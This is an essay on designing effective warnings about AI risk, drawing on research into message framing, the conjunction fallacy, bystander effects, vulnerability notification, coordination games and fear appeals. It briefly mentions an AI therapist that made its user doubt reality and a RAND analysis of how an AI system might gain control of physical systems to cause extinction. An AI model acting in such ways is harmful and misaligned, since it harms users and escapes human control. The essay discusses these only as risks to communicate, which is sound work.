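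Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so a few poorly received phrases could change the ranking.

Participants had to pick a best and a worst message every time, so someone who would be moved by all 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would be moved by none. The ranking therefore shows that extinction messages did worse than the alternatives, but not whether they had any effect. Nobody measured whether participants went on to sign or write anything. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of precision, because a message about jobs differs from one about extinction in much more than its level of detail.

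In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who also worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. But headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about it without reducing concern about immediate harms. Warnings about extinction may therefore change what people worry about even if extinction is a weak theme for a petition.

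Trippenbach's team, which includes staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, openly aims to mobilise the public so that politicians will regulate AI. They take catastrophic risk seriously but propose to campaign on jobs and children because those themes attract more support. They hope the resulting laws, requiring measures such as safety tests and independent audits, will also reduce the larger dangers. They acknowledge that campaigns might instead lead to age limits on chatbots, which would do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

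Moving the public is also different from informing the person who decides. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Even if voters demand action, the official who drafts the law must still decide what to require and of whom. A message about children might persuade that official that AI deserves attention, but to write a rule on testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, the official needs a description of that danger. The experiment did not separately test officials or company executives, who may respond to different details.

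### "How exactly?" and "how likely?"

Critics often complain that extinction warnings don't explain how AI would kill everyone. The one-sentence statement that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023, for example, doesn't describe a pathway. Without one, the critics say, nobody can check the claim or tell which precautions would help.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by three researchers at the US think tank RAND, examines how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but that they could not rule it out. For example, an AI system would need to gain control of the necessary physical systems and keep running without people to maintain it. Listing these requirements is useful even to someone who doubts the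 conclusion, because a government can monitor or block each one.

People who defend the shorter warnings reply that the critics are confusing how a disaster would happen with how likely it is, and that it is possible to estimate the likelihood without knowing the details. In an example Yudkowsky has long used, a novice who plays chess against a grandmaster can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Anyone who could predict all the grandmaster's moves would be as good as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, people should not expect to foresee the plan of an AI system that is much cleverer than they are.

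The chess analogy shows that the lack of a specific scenario is not evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. We expect a grandmaster to beat a novice because grandmasters have done so many times before, and there is no such record for conflicts between people and a superior AI. Someone who declines to describe a pathway to disaster still has to give other reasons for thinking disaster likely, such as evidence that developers cannot control what their models aim for.

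How precisely a warning must describe the pathway to harm also depends on the action it proposes. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence. That would block every pathway that begins with a superintelligent system, so they have less need to say which one they expect. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help guard against engineered diseases but not nuclear war, so its supporters must argue that the danger could come from engineered diseases in particular. Supporters of the broader action can give less detail about the mechanism, but they need a stronger case that the danger is real because their proposal requires giving up much more.

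### Why detailed stories persuade

Adding detail to a prediction sometimes makes people think it more likely, although added detail can never make a prediction more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In experiments published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked other students to estimate the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Typical estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

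The second figure cannot be higher, because every Californian flood of that kind is also a North American flood. In symbols, the probability of A and B both happening is:

**P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)**

The last term is never more than 1, so the product is never more than P(A). The earthquake makes the story more persuasive because it gives the flood a cause. People mistake how coherent the story is for how probable it is.

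People can make the same mistake with an AI scenario that has several steps. Suppose criminals must obtain a model, use it to find an unknown flaw, reach hospitals that have not fixed the flaw, and cause an outage long enough to kill patients. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has a chance of about 6%, but a well-written account could easily make it feel more likely.

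The opposite mistake is to reject the danger because one story about it is improbable. Suppose AI could cause the same disaster in ten ways, each with a 0.5% chance, and at most one of them can happen. The chance of the disaster is then 5%. Proving that one of the ten is impossible lowers that chance only to 4.5%, which still exceeds a 2% threshold. As with the volcanoes near Naples, the sender has to say which event the probability refers to, in this case the single example or the harm as a whole.

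Adding an event to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, but adding evidence can make the original claim more credible. "Attackers will use AI to shut down hospitals, starting in Leeds" is less likely to come true than the same sentence without Leeds. Adding "In a test last week, a model got past the login page" gives a hospital reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

### What precision costs

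Precise warnings can help attackers. To install an update, a hospital needs to know which product is vulnerable and where to get the update. It does not need instructions for breaking in, although its security staff may want enough technical detail to check whether someone already has. The sender can give such details privately to the people who will use them and publish the rest, much as Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026. Being precise without helping attackers is harder for biological weapons, because a full account of the mechanism might tell readers how to make one.

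A precise warning can also be publicly shown to be wrong. A prediction that AI will cause "serious disruption" is too vague to refute, but anyone can check whether attackers shut down a hospital by June. Cautious senders therefore have a reason to stay vague, even though recipients would benefit from knowing whose predictions come true. Stating a probability offers some protection, since an event given a 10% chance should not happen nine times in ten. Taylor's team cites experiments in which forecasters lost less trust after false alarms when people had information about uncertainty. In the team's own study, however, describing a severe event as unlikely reduced concern, so the sender may protect their reputation but get a weaker response.

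A memorable scenario can also draw attention away from other dangers. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The disaster would then speed up the development of superintelligence, which the supplement describes as the greater danger.

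One way to reduce this risk is to describe a step that several scenarios share. Criminals, a hostile government and a terrorist group might all begin by stealing a copy of the model. A developer warned about theft can improve its security without first deciding which of the three is most likely to try.

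## Naming who has to act

Even a precise description of a danger can leave every reader expecting somebody else to deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When several people could act, each feels less responsible than they would alone.

### Why bystanders hesitate

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. The story prompted *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), which tested how the presence of other people affects helping. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. One of the other voices, a recording, then began to choke and plead for help as if having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed only they could hear it, and others believed one or four more people were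 listening.

| Other listeners | Students who reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would have reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The students who did nothing were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

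The last column uses the paper's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one listener reports the seizure and n is the number of listeners. Each student in the largest group was much less likely to help than a lone listener, but there were more of them, so the victim's overall chance of getting help hardly changed. But the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, and nobody in the largest group had.

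In real emergencies, a crowd can even be an advantage. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and this was more likely when more people were present.

The effect of a large audience depends on whether everyone in it is able to help. Any passer-by can call an ambulance, but if only one company can postpone the release of an AI model, a thousand extra readers of a warning cannot make up for that company's failure to act.

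*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation was dangerous, an attacker was present, or helping carried a physical risk, and it disappeared in some dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

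Fischer's team suggests that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly and with less doubt, and that other bystanders can offer physical support. People who read warnings about future AI systems have neither advantage. The danger is hard to see, and like the students on the intercom, they have little idea what the other recipients are doing.

### Asking one person or several

Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam looked for the same effect in e-mail. Posing as a student, they wrote to 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Each message listed either one recipient or five. According to The Tribune's *E-mail individually for better response* (2002), half of the people e-mailed in groups did not reply, compared with 36% of sole recipients. Sole recipients also gave more helpful answers.

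In *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) used a request that took slightly more effort. They asked 400 graduate students for the address of the university library's website, and made it appear that 0, 1, 14 or 49 others had received the same message. The reply rate was 36% among students who saw at most one other recipient and 14% among those who saw 14 or 49. It was almost the same with one other recipient as with none, and no lower with 49 than with 14.

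The effect does not appear every time. Lewis and colleagues used the same group sizes for a request to complete a survey and found no difference in response rates. Blair and colleagues repeat the plausible explanation that people assume any survey has gone to many others, even if theirs is the only name on the e-mail. They also describe Markey's study of 400 chat rooms, in which requests for help took longer to get an answer when more people were present. When the request named one person, the number of people present made almost no difference. Markey did not assign the chat rooms at random, so this is only suggestive evidence that naming someone solves the problem.

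Each of these favours took a minute or two, so naming a company and asking it to give up months of sales is unlikely to have as large an effect.

### Notifying the operators of insecure computers

Security researchers who find the same flaw on thousands of computers have a problem closer to that of someone warning about AI. They must work out which organisation runs each computer and reach somebody there who can fix it. They can also rescan the computers later, so their experiments measure what people did, not just what they intended to do.

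Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory, made headlines around the world in April 2014. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet and found hundreds of thousands of machines still exposed. They looked up the operators' contact addresses and e-mailed a random half of the operators a list of their exposed machines, with a link to a repair guide. Eight days later, 39.5% of the operators they had e-mailed had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of those who had not yet received an e-mail.

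The researchers then surveyed some of the operators who had replied. All 17 who answered had already known about Heartbleed and had done something about it. Most often, machines remained vulnerable because the operators had missed them in their own scans or did not directly control them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that these operators needed to know which of their machines were affected, not more about the danger.

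*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of delivering such notices. The researchers wrote to thousands of organisations about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. They sent some notices straight to the network operators and others to national computer emergency response teams, many of which did not forward them. Writing directly to operators, with full details in the message, worked best and led an additional 11% of contacts to act, compared with a group that received nothing. A second round of messages produced no further repairs.

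*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), by a team led by Ben Stock, covers more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and shows how many notices can fail to arrive. Only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports the team sent reached their recipients. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, but roughly three-quarters of the sites were still vulnerable after a month.

*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) investigated where the messages were getting lost, using about 24,000 more websites. Some had accidentally published their source code through Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, and the others ran an outdated version of the publishing software WordPress. The researchers divided the sites into seven groups. Six received e-mails that differed in format, sender name or tone, and the seventh received nothing during the six-week experiment.

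| Outcome | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed without a notice | 13% | 14% |
| Fixed after a notice | About 24% | About 17% |
| Opened the detailed report | 9–13% | 5–9% |
| Fixed, among those who opened the report | 73–81% | 33–42% |

The last row probably overstates the report's effect, because conscientious owners are more likely both to open a report and to fix their site. For WordPress, only one of the six messages did significantly better than sending nothing. Many WordPress sites update themselves, so the outdated ones may have been sites nobody maintained.

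About one site in seven bounced every e-mail. Spam filters stopped many others. Recipients opened 10% of the messages delivered to Google's mail servers, compared with 37% at smaller providers. Addresses beginning "security@", which should reach the right person, bounced 85% of the time in the first round. E-mails to "info@" were more likely to be read, but often by someone who could not use them. Among the sites with exposed code, 134 opened the message at "info@" and 16 of those went on to the report, compared with 79 and 23 at "abuse@", which usually reaches technical staff.

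Stock and colleagues then tried other channels for sites that had not responded. Among owners of sites with exposed code, 5 of 20 opened the report after a telephone call, and 7 of 30 did after a letter. Across both kinds of site, none of 91 owners opened it after an e-mail to an address the team had found by hand. The manual work took about 60 hours and ended with 19 repaired sites, so it would be hard to repeat for thousands of sites.

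The effect of detail was less clear than in the experiment by Li's team. A friendly message without the technical information got slightly more people to ask for the report, but no more of them fixed their sites. Among owners with exposed code, 24% of those who opened an e-mail but not the report fixed their sites, against 13% of those who received nothing. The few lines in the e-mail may have been enough for some of the owners who opened it.

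Finding the right contact is still difficult. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes it as a new challenge for researchers, because there are now more flaws and they affect more organisations.

### Three tests of an addressee

Even when someone reads a notice, that person may not be responsible for acting on it. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 WordPress owners who had not fixed their sites after someone had opened the report, and 15 replied. Some said they had only registered the web address and were not responsible for the site. Some said the update might stop other parts of the site from working. Six did not think the repair was necessary.

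These replies suggest three tests that a sender can apply before choosing an addressee:

- **Authority:** can they decide to take the protective action?
- **Capacity:** do they have the skills, money and information to carry it out in time?
- **Incentive:** would they be better off acting than not acting?

Sometimes nobody passes all three, and the sender has to choose whom to warn. *Make notifications great again* (2017) describes such a choice for flaws in nameservers, the computers that direct visitors to the right website. The operators could repair the nameservers. Their customers, who owned the web addresses, had more reason to want the repair and could press the operators to make it. Writing directly to the operators worked slightly better. Asking someone to press the person who can act adds another step at which the warning can fail.

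Another option is to supply the missing incentive. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied quarantine, which keeps a vulnerable machine cut off until its owner repairs it. People who warn about AI seldom have that kind of power, but they can sometimes warn a regulator that does.

The tests also apply within an organisation. Of the website operators who told Stock's team about their staffing, 53% had one person to deal with security and 5% had nobody. A large AI developer has the opposite problem, because each of its many teams could assume another is responsible. A warning to "the company" may therefore be less useful than one to the executive who can stop a release.

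### Who could act on an AI risk

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest official assessment of AI risks, does not tell anyone in particular to act. More than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, guided its review of the evidence on advanced AI. It is meant to help policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

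Bengio and colleagues also note that most measures to manage these risks are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some by law. This makes it harder to say who is responsible for acting. The assessment makes no recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to accept the same evidence, but a minister who reads it must still work out who can reduce each risk.

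Who has to act depends on the action as well as the risk. In the invented case, criminals use an AI model to break into hospitals' records systems. The table includes the deployer, an organisation that builds the model into its own product, and the cloud provider, which rents out the computers.

| Possible addressee | What they could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Add safeguards or delay the release | It bears only part of the harm (incentive) |
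| Cloud provider | Cut off a customer who is running attacks | It may not see what its customers are doing (capacity) |
| Deployer | Restrict its product or close suspicious accounts | It cannot change the model or stop others from offering it (authority) |
| Legislature | Make developers liable, or create a regulator | A new law may take longer than the time available (capacity) |
| Regulator | Order tests or a delay | It has only the powers that the law gives it (authority) |
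| User of the records system | Install the update or take the login page offline | It may lack technical staff (capacity) |

A deployer may also know too little about the model to see the danger. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions developers attach to models they share on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template blank.

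The sender can address more than one party in the table, but each needs a separate request. Hospitals can install an update this week while the developer closes accounts and legislators consider liability. A single appeal to "industry, governments and society" gives each of them a reason to wait for the others.

### Companies that will act only together

The hardest case is a protective action that works only if several companies take it. AI developers sometimes argue that slowing down alone would let a less careful rival take the lead, which may be an excuse but may also be true.

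Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that criminals could use against hospitals. Delaying would cost either company $20 million. If either company releases its model, the attacks will go ahead, and each company can expect to lose $50 million through lawsuits and damage to the industry's reputation. If only one company delays, some of its customers will move to the other. The table shows one company's result, depending on what those customers are worth.

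| This company | Its rival | Result if the customers are worth $20 million | Result if they are worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Releases | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Delays | Releases | −$90 million | −$170 million |
| Delays | Delays | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Releases | Delays | −$30 million | +$50 million |

Delaying alone is the worst result in both columns. In the cost-loss model, e, the share of the harm that delaying alone prevents, is zero, so no probability of harm would justify it. A warning that names only this company could fully convince its directors without changing their decision.

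On these numbers, if its rival delays, the company does better by delaying too when the customers are worth less than $30 million, and by releasing its model when they are worth more. At $20 million, it only needs to be confident that its rival will keep its promise to delay. Game theorists call this an assurance game. At $100 million, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by releasing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint delay to a joint release. Promises are then not enough to secure a delay, and a regulator would have to fine a company more than $70 million for releasing.

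Outsiders can't easily tell which game a company is in, but they can ask it for a conditional commitment. A warning to a group of three invented companies might read:

> To the chief executives of Arden, Boreal and Cassia: your next models may help criminals shut down hospitals. Please tell the national AI institute by 1 March whether you will hold back your model until it passes the institute's safety test, if the other two companies do the same. The institute will inspect all three companies. If one breaks the agreement, the institute will tell the others at once and ask the regulator to block the release.

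This message names every company whose refusal would defeat the plan, and makes the same request of each. It also specifies when the commitment begins, who will check it and the penalty for breaking it. A company in an assurance game could not rely on its rivals without the checks, and one in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to comply without the threat to block a release. The sender may also need to warn the competition authority, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products could be illegal.

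A company that would delay if others did has little to lose by saying so. Refusing to say so doesn't prove bad faith, because the company may doubt that the inspections will work, but it suggests that a voluntary agreement will fail. The company can also ignore the request unless a rule requires it to answer.

Governments have used conditional commitments before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, to make staying out less profitable. AI may be a harder case because inspectors would have to check what companies do inside their data centres.

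A company can protect its models from theft, close the accounts of suspected criminals and publish its test results whatever its rivals do. If it says that it cannot slow down unless they do too, the sender of the warning can ask it to do these things first.

### Whether naming a company provokes defence

Some people object that a company named in a warning will defend itself instead of fixing the problem. They expect its lawyers to take charge, its staff to unite in its defense, and the argument to turn to whether the company is to blame. Research on international politics gives this objection some support. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 and found that governments publicly condemned for human rights abuses often continued or even increased some of them, while improving in other respects.

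But public blame can also influence onlookers. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named employers that had broken its rules. Other workplaces nearby in the same industry then complied much better. Johnson estimated that one press release had as much effect as 210 inspections. Singling out one AI developer, as a November 2026 statement did when it called Anthropic unsafe, might likewise affect its rivals more than the company itself. However, the employers in Johnson's study could see which rules to follow to avoid the same treatment, whereas a company that reads a general accusation against a rival may not know what to change.

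A sender can also say who has to act without blaming them. The Heartbleed researchers wrote to operators privately, told them which machines were exposed and pointed them to a guide. Of the 59 human replies, 54 were positive and two were negative, both questioning whether the scan was legal. However, people who felt insulted may not have bothered to reply, and fixing a server is a much smaller request than delaying a product. An AI developer might resist even a polite private warning if acting on it would mean losing a large part of its revenue.

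## Saying what to do

A company named in a warning will still ask what the sender wants it to do. Psychologists have studied the instructions in warnings since the 1960s, when a team at Yale University tried to persuade students to get a tetanus shot.

### The tetanus experiment

Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, compared two ways of making a health leaflet more persuasive. One was to make it more frightening, with graphic descriptions of tetanus and colour photographs of a child having a seizure. The other was to add a specific plan, with a campus map marking the health centre, a list of injection times, and a request that students look through their week and choose a time to go.

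The frightening version improved students' attitudes to the injection and strengthened their intention to have it, but did not make them more likely to turn up. The plan did increase attendance, and Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* (2000), which made the study famous, gives vaccination rates of 28% with the plan and 3% without it. The students were in their final year and probably already knew where the health centre was, so the benefit may have come from deciding when to go.

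The experiment was small. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) lists groups of between 22 and 34 students, so 3% is one student and 28% is fewer than ten. The experiment also doesn't show that instructions are enough on their own, because the plan had no effect unless students had also read something alarming about tetanus. Beyond that, more fear did not lead to more injections.

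### Fear without a remedy

Leventhal later proposed that a frightened person has two problems, the danger and the fear. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte developed this idea into the extended parallel process model, which predicts whether people will tackle the danger or the fear.

In the model, a reader first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the proposed action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A reader who is confident of both acts to control the danger. A reader who doubts either tries to control the fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning as manipulation. For example, a head of IT who hears that nothing the hospital does will keep attackers out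 may decide that the hospital is too small to be a target.

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) combined the results of earlier experiments and found, as predicted, that strong fear with high efficacy produced the most behaviour change, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. However, the final analysis treated a message as high in efficacy if it addressed either kind of efficacy, so it could not show which kind mattered.

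Tannenbaum's team combined results from 248 groups, with 27,372 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement that the action would work or that readers could do it, and 0.21 for messages with neither. This supports the claim that such statements make a warning more persuasive. It contradicts the stronger claim that a frightening message without a remedy backfires, since messages with neither statement still had a positive effect on average.

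Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reviewed only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71).

The reviews disagree partly because most of the experiments in the larger one measured attitudes or intentions rather than behaviour. Another reason is that a message can leave out efficacy without making readers feel helpless. Smokers who see a frightening advertisement already know they could stop smoking, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Few people who read that AI could cause a catastrophe have any such remedy in mind, so for them a warning that proposes no action may be closer to the low-efficacy messages in the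 smaller review, which had no effect on behaviour.

Telling readers that an action will work also seems to matter more than telling them they can take it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Messages that said the action would work had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not. Telling readers they could take the action made no difference (0.29 with the reassurance and 0.31 without).

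That null result is tentative, because only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. In the others, messages that offered reassurance may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Telling someone that a task is easy is also different from making it easier, as the map and timetable did. But the result gives senders a good reason to explain why their proposal would reduce the harm, an explanation that many warnings omit.

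Tannenbaum's team also found that messages recommending a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, had twice the effect of messages recommending a repeated one, such as exercising. Across 21 comparisons, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. If an AI warning has already alarmed its readers, improving the proposal would probably help more than describing a worse catastrophe.

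### Adding instructions to a weather warning

Weather services often leave out the instruction even when they know it. In 2019 the US National Weather Service began testing automated tornado warnings on Twitter that named the towns at risk and gave the number of people, schools and hospitals in the tornado's path, but included no instruction to take shelter.

Sutton, Fischer and Wood (2021), in *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, showed 273 students either a standard warning for Lexington, Kentucky, or one of three versions with instructions. In one, the text told readers to take cover. In another, the graphic told them to go to an interior room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building and keep away from windows. The third included both instructions. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

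| Outcome | Standard | Instruction in text | Instruction in graphic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 3.10 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| Response efficacy | 3.09 | 3.95 | 4.12 | 4.18 |
| Ability to decide what to do | 3.61 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| Understanding | 3.84 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Belief | 4.36 | 4.49 | 4.62 | 4.38 |
| Would look for more information first | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.81 | 3.76 |

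The instructions had large effects on both kinds of efficacy and smaller effects on understanding and deciding. Their placement made little difference. The differences in the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance, so students who knew what to do were just as inclined to check first.

The efficacy scores partly follow from the study's design, because one question asked students whether they could do the actions described in the warning, and the standard warning did not describe any. The experiment shows that people notice when a warning tells them what to do and find it helpful, but it didn't measure behaviour, so we don't know whether they would reach the interior room any sooner.

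The researchers then extended the work to snow squalls and dust storms, which fewer people have experienced. In *Message Design Matters*, Orton, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested whether participants knew what to do after reading a message, and found that this depended on both the hazard and how the message presented the guidance. Common sense can mislead people about an unfamiliar hazard. US forecasters tell drivers caught in a dust storm to pull off the road and turn off their lights, because other drivers may follow the lights and hit the parked car. Someone who had heard only that visibility was about to drop would probably leave their lights on.

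### If-then plans and the overdose letters

The Yale leaflet asked students to decide in advance when they would act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer later called such a decision an implementation intention. It has the form "if situation S arises, I will do B". For example, "When my lecture ends on Tuesday, I will walk to the health centre" links the goal of getting vaccinated to an event that the person will notice, so they don't have to remember the goal or decide again.

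Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested a simple version in 2011 at a company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations. Every employee received a letter with the clinic times, and 33.1% of those who got only this letter were vaccinated. Asking employees to write down a date raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Asking for a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points. This increase is much smaller than the one in the tetanus study, but the experiment was far larger.

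Two trials in California are closer to the problem of warning an expert whose decisions affect other people. In the first (Jason Doctor and colleagues, 2018), the San Diego County medical examiner's office wrote to clinicians who had prescribed drugs to a patient who later died of an overdose. The letter told them of the death and recommended safer ways to prescribe. Over the next few months, the total dose of opioids these clinicians prescribed fell by 9.7% compared with clinicians who did not get a letter. In *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023) followed the clinicians for up to a year and found that the effect persisted.

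The trial measured this change in behaviour through pharmacy records rather than a survey. However, the letter reported a death, addressed the recipient by name, carried official signatures and gave advice, so the trial could not show how much the advice contributed.

*A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating these. The trial randomly assigned 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County to receive either the standard letter or one with an if-then prompt advising them to keep the recommendations close at hand when their next patient came in with pain. The table gives the average weekly amount prescribed per clinician, as the equivalent dose of morphine or diazepam (Valium) in milligrams.

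| Drug and letter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids, standard letter | 157.7 | 103.2 |
| Opioids, letter with prompt | 157.8 | 77.1 |
| Sedatives, standard letter | 54.4 | 43.7 |
| Sedatives, letter with prompt | 51.5 | 30.2 |

These averages leave out the most extreme prescribers. In its main analysis, the team estimated that the prompt reduced opioids by a further 12.9% and sedatives by a further 8.3%. Everyone in the trial received some kind of letter, so the fall in the standard group may partly reflect a general decline in prescribing. If the standard letter worked as well in Los Angeles as in San Diego, the letter and prompt together would have cut opioid doses by about 21%, since 0.903 × 0.871 is roughly 0.79.

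Adding one instruction had a surprisingly large effect. However, Doctor's team designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it was rather small for measuring a 13% one, and somebody should repeat it. The researchers also did not measure whether patients did better, and a lower dose might prevent an overdose or leave someone in pain.

Clear instructions do not always change prescribing. In *Effect of Pharmacist Email Alerts on Concurrent Prescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines*, pharmacists emailed US military clinicians about living patients who were taking a dangerous combination of drugs. The emails identified the patient and listed steps such as tapering the dose, but they did not detectably reduce the prescriptions. A warning that a patient might die may be easier to ignore than news that a patient has died. This would fit the tetanus experiment, in which the plan worked only for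 people who already had some reason to be alarmed.

### What a usable action contains

None of these experiments tested every part of an instruction separately. Together with the cost-loss model, though, they suggest that a usable action has six parts: a verb, an object, a first step, a sign of completion, a cost and a reason it would work. The hospital's instruction to install update 4.2 could include them all:

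> Install update 4.2 on every server that runs Tallow, starting with the one that hosts the login page. You have finished when each server's status screen shows "4.2". Allow two hours, during which staff will need paper notes. The update closes the flaw that attackers are using.

The verb should name an action that others can observe the recipient taking. Anyone can see whether a hospital has installed an update, but two managers could disagree for months about whether it has "addressed" a threat. The verb's object specifies how much to do, which in this case means updating every server, not only the one with the login page.

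A warning that names a first step gives the recipient something to do today, as the map did for the students. Health educators check leaflets for the same quality with the PEMAT, a scale that scores how easy a text is to act on. If the warning doesn't explain how to tell when the work is done, a cautious recipient may carry on too long, and a busy one may stop after the first server.

The cost and the reason help the recipient decide whether to act at all. The cost corresponds to C, the cost of acting, and the reason to e, the share of the loss that acting would prevent. If the sender leaves out the cost to make the proposal more attractive, the recipient may abandon it on discovering the cost later. For example, a head of IT who discovers at midday that the update will take the records system down for two hours may cancel it, but could have scheduled it for the night if told in advance.

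### Three proposals about AI

Proposals about AI vary widely in how many of these parts they include. The table compares three common kinds, with invented details where a real proposal would need specifics. The third concerns a model's ability to find software flaws, which helps defenders repair programs and attackers break into them.

| Part | "Make AI risk a priority" | "Pause training above a stated level" | "Restrict this capability to vetted users" |
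|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Make a priority | Pause | Restrict |
| Object | The risk in general | Training runs that use more than 10²⁶ calculations | The model's ability to find software flaws |
| First step | None | List current runs and stop those above the limit | Switch the ability off for all accounts |
| Sign of completion | None | Inspectors find no run above the limit for six months | Testers with ordinary accounts cannot use it |
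| Cost | Unknown | Six months of delayed models and revenue | Lost sales, and delays for honest users |
| Reason it would work | None | More training produces more dangerous abilities, and safety research can catch up | Most criminals would fail the checks |

A minister who agrees to make AI risk a priority can comply by giving a speech. The phrase is easy to accept because it doesn't say what should become less of a priority. This also makes it useful for collecting signatures, since a more specific demand tends to lose some supporters. A usable version would name a trade-off:

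> Move £30 million of this year's research budget to testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Begin by asking the national laboratories for proposals. The work is finished when two teams have tested every model on the attached list. The money would come from the programme for self-driving buses. The tests would show which models need safeguards before release.

Some readers who supported the original statement will reject this proposal, perhaps because they like the buses or think the laboratories are too slow. They can now say so, and the sender can revise it.

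The pause is specific enough to carry out, but its last row is disputable. Developers can sometimes give a model new abilities without exceeding the limit, for example by training it more efficiently, and rivals may continue. The six months will also achieve little unless somebody uses them to make the next model safer, so the sender should say what work the pause is meant to allow.

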